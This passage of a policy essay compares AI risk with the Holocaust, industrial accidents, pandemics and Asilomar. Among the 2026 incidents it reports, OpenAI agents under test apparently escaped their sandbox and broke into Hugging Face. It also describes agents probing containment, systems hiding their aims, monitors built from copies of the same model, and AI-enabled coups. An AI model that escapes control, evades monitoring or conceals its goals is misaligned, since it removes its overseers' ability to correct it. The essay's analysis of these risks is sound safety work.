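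Cantrill calls fears that AI will destroy humanity on its own "worse than nonsense", because they draw attention away from the ways people may abuse it. He wants governments to enforce existing laws. He would not ban any kind of program, just as he would not have banned tabulating machines in the 1920s. He also thinks Facebook was wrong to ignore the growing violence against the Rohingya.

His history supports the first half of this argument better than the second. IBM's conduct is a good reason to worry about what a profitable company will sell to a violent government, but it is no evidence about whether an AI system could do harm by itself, since a card sorter could not plan or act. His remedy also fits his own example poorly. German law supported the persecution. In the United States, the Treasury investigator Harold Carter had plenty of evidence in 1943 that IBM had broken the law on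 trading with the enemy, but Watson had become too useful to the American war effort for anyone to act against him.

### Arendt on Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann was the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the killing centres. Israeli agents captured him in Argentina in 1960, and a court in Jerusalem tried him the following year and sentenced him to death. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, a German Jew who had fled to the United States, reported on the trial for *The New Yorker* and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* in 1963.

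Arendt thought Adolf Eichmann was a careerist who spoke in clichés, not the monster she had expected. She wrote that he had no motives apart from his eagerness for promotion, and that "he merely, to put the matter colloquially, never realized what he was doing". She meant that he never looked at his work from the point of view of the people he sent to their deaths, although he knew where the trains were going. She called this the banality of evil. She did not think it excused him, and she agreed that he should hang.

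Historians now think Arendt was largely wrong about Eichmann. Bettina Stangneth, in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, studied long interviews he gave in Argentina in the 1950s to Willem Sassen, a Dutch Nazi. Speaking among friends, Eichmann boasted of his work and regretted that the Nazis had not killed all the Jews of Europe. His performance as a dull official in Jerusalem was partly a defence strategy. Arendt's idea of the banality of evil may still describe other people, and Browning thinks she found an important concept but chose the wrong example.

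Critics of AI companies have borrowed the idea to describe employees who think about pay and promotion but never about what their work may do. Some people inside the companies are willing to discuss the danger but refuse to debate anyone who compares them to Nazis. They have a good case, because Eichmann wanted his victims dead and no AI engineer has been shown to want anything similar.

Even as a description of thoughtlessness, the comparison doesn't fit many of the people critics apply it to. Evan Hubinger, for example, has warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, so he has plainly thought about the outcome, and he still works at Anthropic. Critics should ask him whether his reasons for staying are good enough, which is a different complaint from Arendt's. Her idea is more useful for someone further from the danger, such as an engineer who improves a face-matching program without asking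 which police force has bought it.

### Anders on Auschwitz and Hiroshima

The philosopher Günther Anders attributed the problem to the limits of imagination. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) he described a growing gap between what people can make and what they can picture or feel. He later called the people of the atomic age "inverted utopians" because they produce things they cannot imagine, whereas ordinary utopians imagine things they cannot produce.

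Anders thought that people become less able to respond emotionally as the number of victims grows. A single murder horrifies them, and they can perhaps feel something about ten, but six million is only a number to them. He therefore linked Auschwitz and Hiroshima, though he knew how different they were. In both cases, people doing jobs inside a large apparatus helped to kill on a scale they could not imagine, and many later pointed out how small their own part had been.

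Anders wrote to people connected with both Hiroshima and the Holocaust. In 1959 he began a correspondence with Claude Eatherly, who had flown the weather plane that reported clear skies over Hiroshima and who said that guilt had ruined his life. Anders called him the opposite of Eichmann, because Eatherly did not use the machinery as an excuse. The journalist William Bradford Huie later argued that Eatherly's guilt was largely an invention. In 1964 Anders published *We Sons of Eichmann*, an open letter to Eichmann's son Klaus. In it he told Klaus that everyone now lived in a world of such machinery and invited him to join the movement against nuclear weapons.

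Anders's account fits Hiroshima better than Auschwitz. An airman several miles up could fail to imagine the people below, but the guards at Auschwitz saw and heard their victims every day. They lacked pity, having learned from Nazi ideology to withhold it.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz applied Anders's ideas to AI in a 2019 article, *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley*. She argued that people should deliberately exercise their moral imagination so that their capacity for responsibility does not weaken as they rely more on machines. In her work on weapons, she doubts that a person who approves targets suggested by software is really in control, since people tend to trust the machine and the system works faster than they can think. An army could require more time for each decision, but it would then lose some of the speed for which it bought the system.

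Developers of advanced AI cannot calculate the effects of their systems as the bomb's designers could. They need to find out what those systems will do, as well as imagine the effects better.

### Uniqueness and trivialisation

Many people object to any comparison between the Holocaust and a present danger. People debating AI have said little about such comparisons, but climate campaigners have argued about them for more than thirty years. Tollerton (2024), in *‘Never right to make comparisons’?*, traces that argument back to 1989, when the US senator Al Gore wrote of "An Ecological Kristallnacht", referring to the Nazi attacks on Jewish homes, shops and synagogues in November 1938.

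At the UN climate conference in 2021, Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, said that future generations would judge leaders who failed to act more harshly than the politicians who ignored Nazi Germany. He warned of a genocide "indirectly, by negligence, recklessness". The Board of Deputies of British Jews rebuked him, and within hours he apologised and said such comparisons are never right.

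One objection to Holocaust comparisons is that they trivialise the victims by turning them into shorthand for anything bad. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, made this complaint in 2021 about the phrase "Climate Holocaust". Comparisons with AI can do the same, particularly when writers rank disasters by size, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in calling even the worst past catastrophes "mere ripples". Someone who mentions six million deaths only to say that AI could kill a thousand times as many is using the victims merely to convey scale.

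Tollerton replies that a ban on all comparisons would defeat the purpose of remembering. When the Holocaust museum in Washington rejected every analogy in 2019, during a dispute over the detention of migrants, a large group of scholars protested that this made learning from the past almost impossible. The sociologist Jeffrey Alexander had described the underlying dilemma in 2002: people use the Holocaust as the standard for judging other crimes because they treat it as unlike any of them. Tollerton recommends comparing particular features, such as how bystanders behaved, without claiming that the events are alike.

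Another objection is that the comparison ends discussion, because neither side can easily compromise once one has called the other Nazis. In an opinion piece in Nu Detroit, a Jewish publication, one writer argues that such rhetoric is "not even working" because Americans like to think of the Holocaust as a settled evil with foreign villains, so a reminder of it does not make them examine their own conduct. She offers no measurement of this, but Welby's experience fits her view, since the news was soon about his apology and not about emissions.

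Engineers can be described in less inflammatory terms. Tollerton discusses the scholar Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subjects", meaning people who are neither perpetrators nor passive bystanders but who contribute to a harm or benefit from it. A programmer at an AI company could accept that description and argue about what follows from it, which hardly anyone could do after being called an Eichmann.

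The most important objection for AI is that the comparison misdescribes unintended harm. Welby's "genocide by negligence" is a contradiction under the 1948 Convention, which defines genocide as requiring intent. Tollerton's defence of comparing bystanders does not resolve this problem, because a bystander in the 1930s could see that somebody meant to hurt the Jews, whereas a person who ignores emissions or an unsafe AI system is ignoring a hazard.

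Tollerton also finds that the causes of the Holocaust make it a poor comparison for climate change. Some historians trace part of Nazi policy to a fear that Germany would run short of land and food. The fear was mistaken, and after the war Europe grew more food than it needed. Using this history to demand drastic action on the climate risks suggesting that alarm about the future is itself the danger. He thinks the Rwandan genocide of 1994 is a better comparison, because Rwanda had a real shortage of farmland.

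The Nazis believed, falsely, that they were saving their people from destruction, and sceptics could cite them against anyone who wants emergency powers to prevent AI from causing human extinction. Answering the sceptics requires evidence that the threat from AI is real, which the Holocaust cannot supply. But they would still have reason to distrust emergency powers, because people have used the belief that everything is at stake to justify terrible things.

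### State misuse and misalignment

Misalignment has little in common with the Holocaust. The Nazis chose their victims out of hatred, and millions of people knowingly took part. A misaligned AI system that killed people would probably do so because they were in the way, whatever group they belonged to. The precedent can help people think about the duties of those who build such a system, but it gives no reason to expect one to be dangerous.

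The Holocaust is a much better precedent for deliberate misuse of AI by a state. A government that wanted to destroy a minority would still need to identify its members, find them and move or kill them, and AI could help with each task. Suppliers would face the choice that Watson faced, and foreign governments would have a legal duty to act.

AI might also remove the need for many people to take part. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum stresses that the Holocaust would have been impossible without the participation of millions of Germans and other Europeans. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A few people could also carry out mass murder this way if machines replaced the clerks, drivers and guards. Human refusal is a weak safeguard,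 as Browning's policemen showed, but it has sometimes worked. In October 1943 ordinary Danes hid their Jewish neighbours and helped more than 7,000 of them escape by boat to Sweden.

Earlier that year, members of the Dutch resistance had dressed as policemen, entered the population registry in Amsterdam and set fire to the records. The fire destroyed only some of them, and the Germans executed twelve of the men. A modern state keeps copies of its databases in several places, so people could not rely on being able to destroy them. It would be safer to decide in advance what governments may record, or use AI to infer, about people's religion and ancestry.

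## Chernobyl, Bhopal and the idea of a warning disaster

People who worry that AI might cause deaths nobody intends usually cite industrial accidents as precedents. These accidents also feature in the argument that governments will regulate AI only after a warning disaster, a limited disaster that persuades people to prevent a larger one.

### The test at Chernobyl

On the night of 25 April 1986, engineers at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were preparing to test a safety measure. If the station lost outside electricity, the pumps that cooled reactor 4 would need power for about a minute until the diesel generators took over. The engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could supply that power as it slowed down.

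The regional grid controller had asked them to wait several hours because Kyiv needed the electricity, so a poorly prepared night shift ran the test. The reactor's power fell much too low, and to raise it the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction. Two flaws in the design made this extremely dangerous:

- When cooling water boiled into steam, the reaction sped up, because steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. Extra heat made more steam, which produced more heat.
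- The rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. A fully withdrawn rod pushed water out of the bottom of the core as it went back in, which briefly sped up the reaction there.

At 1.23 a.m. the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods started to descend, the power surged, and explosions tore the reactor open. It had no full containment building, and the fire released radioactive material for about ten days.

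Soviet specialists had noticed the problem with the rods at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how serious it was. The authorities had also kept quiet about a 1975 accident in a similar reactor near Leningrad. They waited about 36 hours to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant, and told the public about the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

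The Chernobyl explosion killed two workers, and 28 workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of later deaths vary widely. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, predicted in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, and Greenpeace put the toll at about 93,000. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) gives a range from hundreds to tens of thousands.

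The estimates differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about how very small doses affect very large populations. The usual assumption is that one sievert of radiation adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and that smaller doses add proportionally less. On this assumption, if 100 million people each received a thousandth of a sievert, about 5,000 would die of cancer as a result (100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05). If doses that small are harmless, the radiation would kill no one. Researchers cannot tell which is right by counting cancer deaths, because 5,000 more would be undetectable among the roughly 20 million that such a population would have anyway.

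The economic damage from Chernobyl was clearer. Belarus estimated its losses at $235 billion over 30 years, and about 350,000 people in three countries eventually had to leave their homes. CNAS describes the exclusion zone as twice the size of London.

### Three Mile Island and Bhopal

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. The operators believed it had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. A misleading reading on another instrument made them think the reactor held too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity, and the accident caused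 no proven deaths, though the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

Bhopal was far deadlier. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid, at a pesticide plant in central India. The mixture overheated, and about 40 tonnes of gas drifted over people sleeping nearby. The tank's refrigeration was off, the equipment for neutralising escaping gas was inadequate, and workers had disconnected the flare tower for repairs. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and many later estimates exceed 15,000. Union Carbide, an American company that owned just over half of the firm running the plant, has always blamed sabotage by an employee, but that would not explain why the safety equipment was out of use.

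By the official count, Bhopal immediately killed over a hundred times as many people as Chernobyl. People debating AI still refer mostly to Chernobyl, perhaps because its fallout reached rich countries. "Chernobyl-scale" is a poor measure because it could mean 30 deaths, tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A law that defines catastrophe by deaths would also rank the three accidents differently from one that defines it by cost.

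### Perrow and his critics

The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and concluded that better operators would not have been enough to prevent the accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will sooner or later produce accidents. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that staff cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can interrupt the sequence. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, however rare they are.

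A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power. A university is also complex, but people there usually have weeks to sort out a problem, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they add complexity and encourage people to take more risks.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which all did dangerous work with few serious accidents. Leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly, and junior people could stop an operation. On a carrier, for example, even a low-ranking sailor can halt a landing if something is on the deck.

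Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons, whose safety record looked excellent. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described many close calls hidden behind that record. One night during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off alarms at other airfields. Somebody had wired the alarm wrongly at one in Wisconsin, so pilots ran to nuclear-armed aircraft believing that a war had started, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

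Sagan thought this evidence favoured Perrow, though it doesn't quite settle the dispute. Perrow's supporters can say that a system without an accident will still have one, while his critics can blame any accident on a badly run organisation. His theory fits Three Mile Island closely but Bhopal much less well, because the danger of storing a deadly chemical with the refrigeration off was obvious without a theory of complexity.

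Bhopal shows why safeguards give less protection than their number suggests. Suppose each of three safeguards fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a million (0.01³). But if a single decision to save money can disable all of them, the chance that they fail together may be close to one in 100. AI developers have the same problem when they use copies of one model to check the work of other copies, because the copies are likely to overlook the same things.

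AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, have both of Perrow's features. They interact with software their developers have never seen, and they act faster than people can follow. The reactor precedent is too reassuring, however, because an agent can search for gaps in its containment, which steam in a reactor cannot do. Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes recent models as pursuing an objective by whatever means will achieve it. A barrier that contains random faults may not contain a system that keeps trying different ways around it. The habits that the Berkeley group admired also took years to develop around equipment that changed slowly, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

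### Waiting for an AI Chernobyl

Russell has become the main source for the claim that only a disaster will make governments act. He told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one leading AI company considered a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate". In the conversation that Gardels reports, Russell said the executive expected governments not to intervene until such a disaster happened, and saw the alternative as a much bigger catastrophe later that might be irreversible. Russell does not share this resignation, and told AFP that letting companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth was "a total dereliction of duty", as Fortune (2026) reported.

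The executive is anonymous and the remark is second-hand, but others in the industry seem to think similarly. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were planning for the political aftermath of a catastrophe. According to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, several insiders expected a major incident, probably a cyberattack, within six to twelve months. Executives thought serious regulation had little chance before then, and they wanted to brief Congress before angry lawmakers started drafting laws.

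Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar forecast to *The Guardian* in November. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he said, as quoted in Landymore's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (2026). He had in mind an attack that cuts off electricity over a huge area or stops the world's payment systems for a week. He thought people would recover and that world leaders "other than Trump" would take notice. He compared the AI incidents of the summer to Three Mile Island, according to a Hungarian news report, 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026).

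Dario Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called this "far-fetched". OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The earlier accidents offer some evidence on a separate question, whether a disaster would lead to good laws.

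### What governments and companies changed

| Accident | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | American plants improved control rooms and training, and their owners set up a body to inspect one another | Soviet designers did not correct their own reactors |
| Bhopal, 1984 | In 1986 the US made companies disclose toxic chemicals, and India passed a broad environmental law | Soil and groundwater near the plant remained polluted, and victims received little money |
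| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet engineers modified reactors of the same type, and governments agreed to report accidents that could affect other countries | The plant's other reactors went back into service, and the last ran until 2000 |

Some of these changes came quickly. American power companies created their inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, within nine months of Three Mile Island. They knew that a bad accident at any plant could close all of them. Governments adopted the convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. Both superpowers signed it, although they had not agreed on international control of the bomb even after Hiroshima. The convention was easier to agree on because neither country wanted a reactor to explode and neither had to give up a weapon.

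People with little power gained much less. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, about $840 for each of the 558,000 people the government later counted as injured. In 2010, an Indian court convicted seven former managers and sentenced each to two years in prison.

Three Mile Island gives reason to doubt that the 2026 incidents will be enough of a warning. The accident led to real improvements in the United States, but the Chernobyl disaster still happened in the Soviet Union seven years later. Soviet reactors had a different design, and Soviet officials blamed Three Mile Island on capitalism. AI companies in different countries use more similar methods, so they should find it easier to apply lessons from each other's accidents, provided that the company involved publishes what went wrong.

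### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Landymore describes other cases of agents attacking or tampering with government and corporate systems. These incidents resemble the danger that AI researchers describe more closely than Chernobyl does, because the agents took actions that nobody had ordered.

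Other attacks that people group with them involve a person misusing AI. Digital Trends mentions rogue agents in an attack on South Korean banks, but CrowdStrike, a security company, attributes the operation to an attacker who used AI tools. A US government watchdog also examined the danger of misuse, and its testers got four popular chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks, as Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* reports. OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT. The cause matters when lawmakers choose a remedy, because a law that makes developers contain their agents would do little about a criminal using a freely downloadable model.

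The incidents got attention. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, urged Congress to investigate them as systemic failures (*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, lawmakers asked how to hold developers liable (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). That month, 64 per cent of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast.

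Binding rules have been slower to arrive. The heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, but it is voluntary. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) describes several bills but no consensus on which ideas should become law. Proposals include federal safety standards, independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" to stop a system. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. The Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and some Republicans also favour restrictions, but Trump resists anything that might slow the industry.

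It is too early to say that the warning failed. Congress took almost two years after Bhopal to pass its law on toxic chemicals, and the Associated Press report came less than five months after the Hugging Face attack. The incidents were also not the only source of pressure on Congress. Senators were worried that advanced chips might reach China, and several states had already passed their own AI laws. Roughly as one would expect of incidents that killed nobody, they have so far put AI control on the agenda without producing a federal law.

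According to Mediafax's *Un laureat Nobel avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea provoca un „Cernobîl digital”*, Hinton wants governments to require independent tests before a company releases a model, much as regulators do for medicines. Having such a proposal ready could help a great deal after a disaster, when legislators are in a hurry. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

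### The cost of overreaction

Some people fear the opposite outcome, that one disaster will make the public reject a useful technology. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, compares AI to the airship, which he says never recovered from the burning of the *Hindenburg* in 1937 (quoted in Futurism's *Blast Radius*). An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, warns that an AI Chernobyl could delay new medicines and let China overtake the United States. Nuclear power is a stronger precedent than the airship, because aeroplanes were already replacing airships before the *Hindenburg* burned.

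Coal smoke kills people every day without making news. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. If that is roughly right, people have died because reactors were closed or never built. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's reactor closures after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, caused about 1,100 deaths a year, mostly because more coal was burned. Ten years at that rate would mean 11,000 deaths, more than some estimates of Chernobyl's total death toll.

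The economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang estimated that the slowdown in reactor construction caused by Chernobyl led to the loss of about 318 million years of life worldwide. Even if the true figure were a hundredth of that, about 3 million years, it would exceed the 1.2 million years lost to cancer if the accident eventually causes 60,000 cancer deaths and each takes away 20 years.

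The largest figures depend on how many reactors countries would have built without the accidents, which nobody can observe. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the accident at Three Mile Island, but slower growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and rising construction costs would have stopped many of them anyway. Governments could also have reduced the deaths by cleaning up coal plants. The German estimate is more reliable because the reactors existed and researchers could compare how power stations operated before and after the closures.

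These studies are a good reason to count the harm that a safety rule causes as well as the harm it prevents. They are weaker evidence against strict rules for AI. Researchers could compare the known harm from coal smoke with the harm reactors had done, but nobody can yet make that comparison for advanced AI, because both the medicines a pause might delay and the deaths it might prevent are uncertain. A society can resume work on a technology it stopped too soon, but this doesn't help people who die waiting for a drug.

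### Survivors

Hinton assumes in his forecast that "we could recover". A disaster can serve as a warning only if enough people survive it, understand what caused it and still have the power to prevent the next one. The known nuclear accidents all met these conditions, but that doesn't show that AI accidents will. If the first serious AI failure ended human control, nobody would be able to draw lessons from it.

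The 2026 incidents are somewhat reassuring because the agents misbehaved visibly while people could still stop them. Researchers had worried that a misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. The incidents show that at least some systems misbehave visibly before that point, but the record would not include a system that successfully concealed its aims.

Russell says most of the people he talks to believe AI will escape control before researchers learn how to control it. If they are right, new testing rules would not be enough after a warning disaster. Governments would also have to slow AI development until research on controlling it caught up.

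A simple calculation can make the anonymous executive's preference look reasonable. In a world of 8.3 billion people, a disaster that killed 10,000 would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by slightly more than one in a million. But a company could use the same calculation to excuse letting a disaster it foresaw happen, and nobody can promise that the deaths would lead to better laws. Three Mile Island showed how a stuck valve and a misleading light could defeat trained staff, and the Bhopal disaster still happened five years later.

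People can also learn from failures that kill no one. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. NASA has received thousands of these reports, and many describe dangers that someone noticed in time. AI companies could report escapes and near-escapes to a similar body, including those outsiders would never have discovered.

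## Pandemics, laboratory escapes and the Asilomar conference

The amount of radioactive fuel at Chernobyl and poisonous gas at Bhopal limited the harm each accident could do. A virus multiplies in each person it infects, so a pandemic stops only when the virus runs out of people it can infect. This is one reason the 2023 statement on extinction named pandemics alongside nuclear war. People debating AI also cite the best-known case of scientists halting their own research, which took place in biology and led to the Asilomar conference of 1975.

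### Deaths in 1918 and from COVID-19

Estimates of the death toll of the 1918–1920 influenza pandemic differ by a factor of about six. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* reports that estimates rose from 21.5 million in the 1920s to between 24.7 and 39.3 million in 1991, and then to about 50 million in 2002, with an upper limit of 100 million. A 2018 study by Peter Spreeuwenberg and colleagues put the toll lower, at about 17 million.

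Much of the disagreement concerns countries with poor records. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts instead of registered deaths and found that Japan had lost about 2 million people, at least four times the earlier estimates. Some of that loss may not have been deaths, because a drop in births also lowers a population count.

Governments have reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO), but many people died without being tested. The WHO therefore estimated excess deaths, meaning those above the number expected from earlier years. Its estimate for 2020 and 2021 was 14.9 million, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. The Economist, whose model also covers later years, estimates roughly 27 million, or about 0.3 per cent of the world's population. If the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 million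 people, it killed nearly 3 per cent of the population at the time.

### Harm that copies itself

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, to describe how a disease spreads. R is the average number of people each case infects, so after n rounds of infection, one case has led to Rⁿ new ones. *Pandemics Throughout History* gives a median R of 2.1 for the influenza of 1889, which spread around the world in four months. At that rate, one case would lead to about 2.2 billion new cases after 29 rounds (2.1²⁹), more than the number of people alive at the time. If each round took three days, this would take about three months. Real epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect, so the formula describes only their early growth.

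An outbreak that started with ten cases instead of one would reach the same total only about three rounds of infection, or nine days, sooner. It matters much more whether R, the average number of people each case infects, is above 1. When R is below 1, one initial case leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself, so an outbreak with an R of 0.9 ends after an average of ten cases.

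Fast copying also leaves little time to react. If infections double every three days, an outbreak that has infected 1 per cent of a country's population could infect most of it in about three weeks. Officials who wait for a limited disaster to persuade the public may act too late.

Early isolation can work. Humphreys (2018), in *The influenza of 1918*, writes that the virus infected nearly every human alive, but American Samoa escaped. Its governor kept ships away, and the territory recorded no influenza deaths. Nearby Western Samoa let in a ship from New Zealand in November 1918 and lost about a fifth of its people.

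### Sverdlovsk and the 1977 influenza

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported escapes of pathogens from laboratories between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 infected people in the wider community and 29 caused deaths. The true number of escapes is probably higher, because institutions have good reasons not to report them.

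The Soviet government concealed an anthrax leak for years. In April 1979, staff at a military plant in Sverdlovsk that produced anthrax removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. Soviet officials reported 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article put them as high as a thousand. The toll cannot be verified because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only 13 years later.

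Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak stayed local. An influenza virus that appeared in north-east China in 1977 spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950 that had since died out in people. Influenza viruses change constantly as they circulate, so somebody had almost certainly kept this one in storage. It mainly affected people aged 26 or under, who had no immunity to it, and 76 per cent of the cadets at the US Air Force Academy fell ill within nine days. The illness was mild, with a lower death rate than seasonal influenza.

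Dhawan and colleagues attribute the 1977 outbreak to an accidental release during laboratory work. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, think a vaccine trial is more likely. The virus appeared in three places at almost the same time, which a single laboratory accident would not easily explain, and Soviet and Chinese scientists had been testing live influenza vaccines. A leading Chinese virologist privately told a colleague that the trials had involved several thousand military recruits. The WHO ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, but it relied largely on assurances from the laboratories concerned.

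Rozo and Gronvall conclude that the case is weak evidence about the danger of research accidents. If they are right, it may be better evidence about AI, because the people running a vaccine trial would have released the virus on purpose, believing it was safe, just as AI companies release products that have passed their tests. In 1955 the American firm Cutter Laboratories sold polio vaccine that had passed the required safety tests but still contained live virus, and children who received it infected members of their families.

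The table compares four of the cases that Dhawan and colleagues examined.

| Release | How far it spread | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cutter polio vaccine, US, 1955 | Mostly within families | 164 people severely paralysed, 10 deaths |
| Influenza, 1977 | Worldwide | Mostly mild illness, number of deaths disputed |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No known spread between people | 66 deaths by the official count |
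| Equine encephalitis, Venezuela and Colombia, 1995 (probably from a laboratory) | Two countries, through mosquitoes | At least 100,000 cases, about 300 deaths |

Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Dhawan and colleagues list warning signs that a laboratory might be involved in an outbreak, but say these can only suggest a hypothesis about where it began.

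### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine genes from bacteria with those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the virus's genes might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg agreed not to put the combined DNA into bacteria.

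Other scientists soon learned to move genes between species using recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

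In February 1975, about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The scientists had little data on the risks. After four days they agreed, over the objections of some prominent participants, that research should resume under strict rules.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, issued the rules in July 1976. They matched each kind of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing. They also set three levels of biological containment. For the middle level, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. This barrier would still work if human error defeated the physical one, unlike the safeguards at Bhopal, which failed together.

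The guidelines included a procedure for changing them. As researchers gained experience and found little danger, the NIH began to relax the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments.

### Successful caution or false alarm

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) considers the conference a success. He argues that scientists won the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work, and that they avoided restrictive national laws. But he accepts that the colleagues who saw no danger were right, since researchers have done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

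That record puts a limit on the average risk. When something has not happened in N independent trials, statisticians often take 3/N as the highest plausible chance per trial. For 300 million experiments, that is one in 100 million. But most of those experiments were ordinary, so we can infer little from this figure about the few that might be unusually dangerous.

A precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist. The pause delayed some experiments for about seven months, and the NIH could loosen its rules later. If Berg's critics had been wrong, waiting for proof of danger before acting would have done far more harm, because nobody could have recalled a new disease.

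Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that scientists chose which risks to discuss, wrote the rules and left the public to accept the result. The meeting set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg argues that such uses were still far off. This is reasonable for gene therapy but less so for weapons, because the Soviet Union was already expanding a secret programme. The scientists' institutions also had money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause.

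Berg says that scientists settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form, but Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, remembers angry hearings, attempts to stop the research in court and five years of recriminations. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments and asked a board of residents to study them. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the city passed an ordinance in 1977. The National Library of Medicine overlooks this ordinance when it says that none of the proposed legal controls became law. The board's members were not experts in the field, so their report is good evidence that the public could have had a larger part in the decision.

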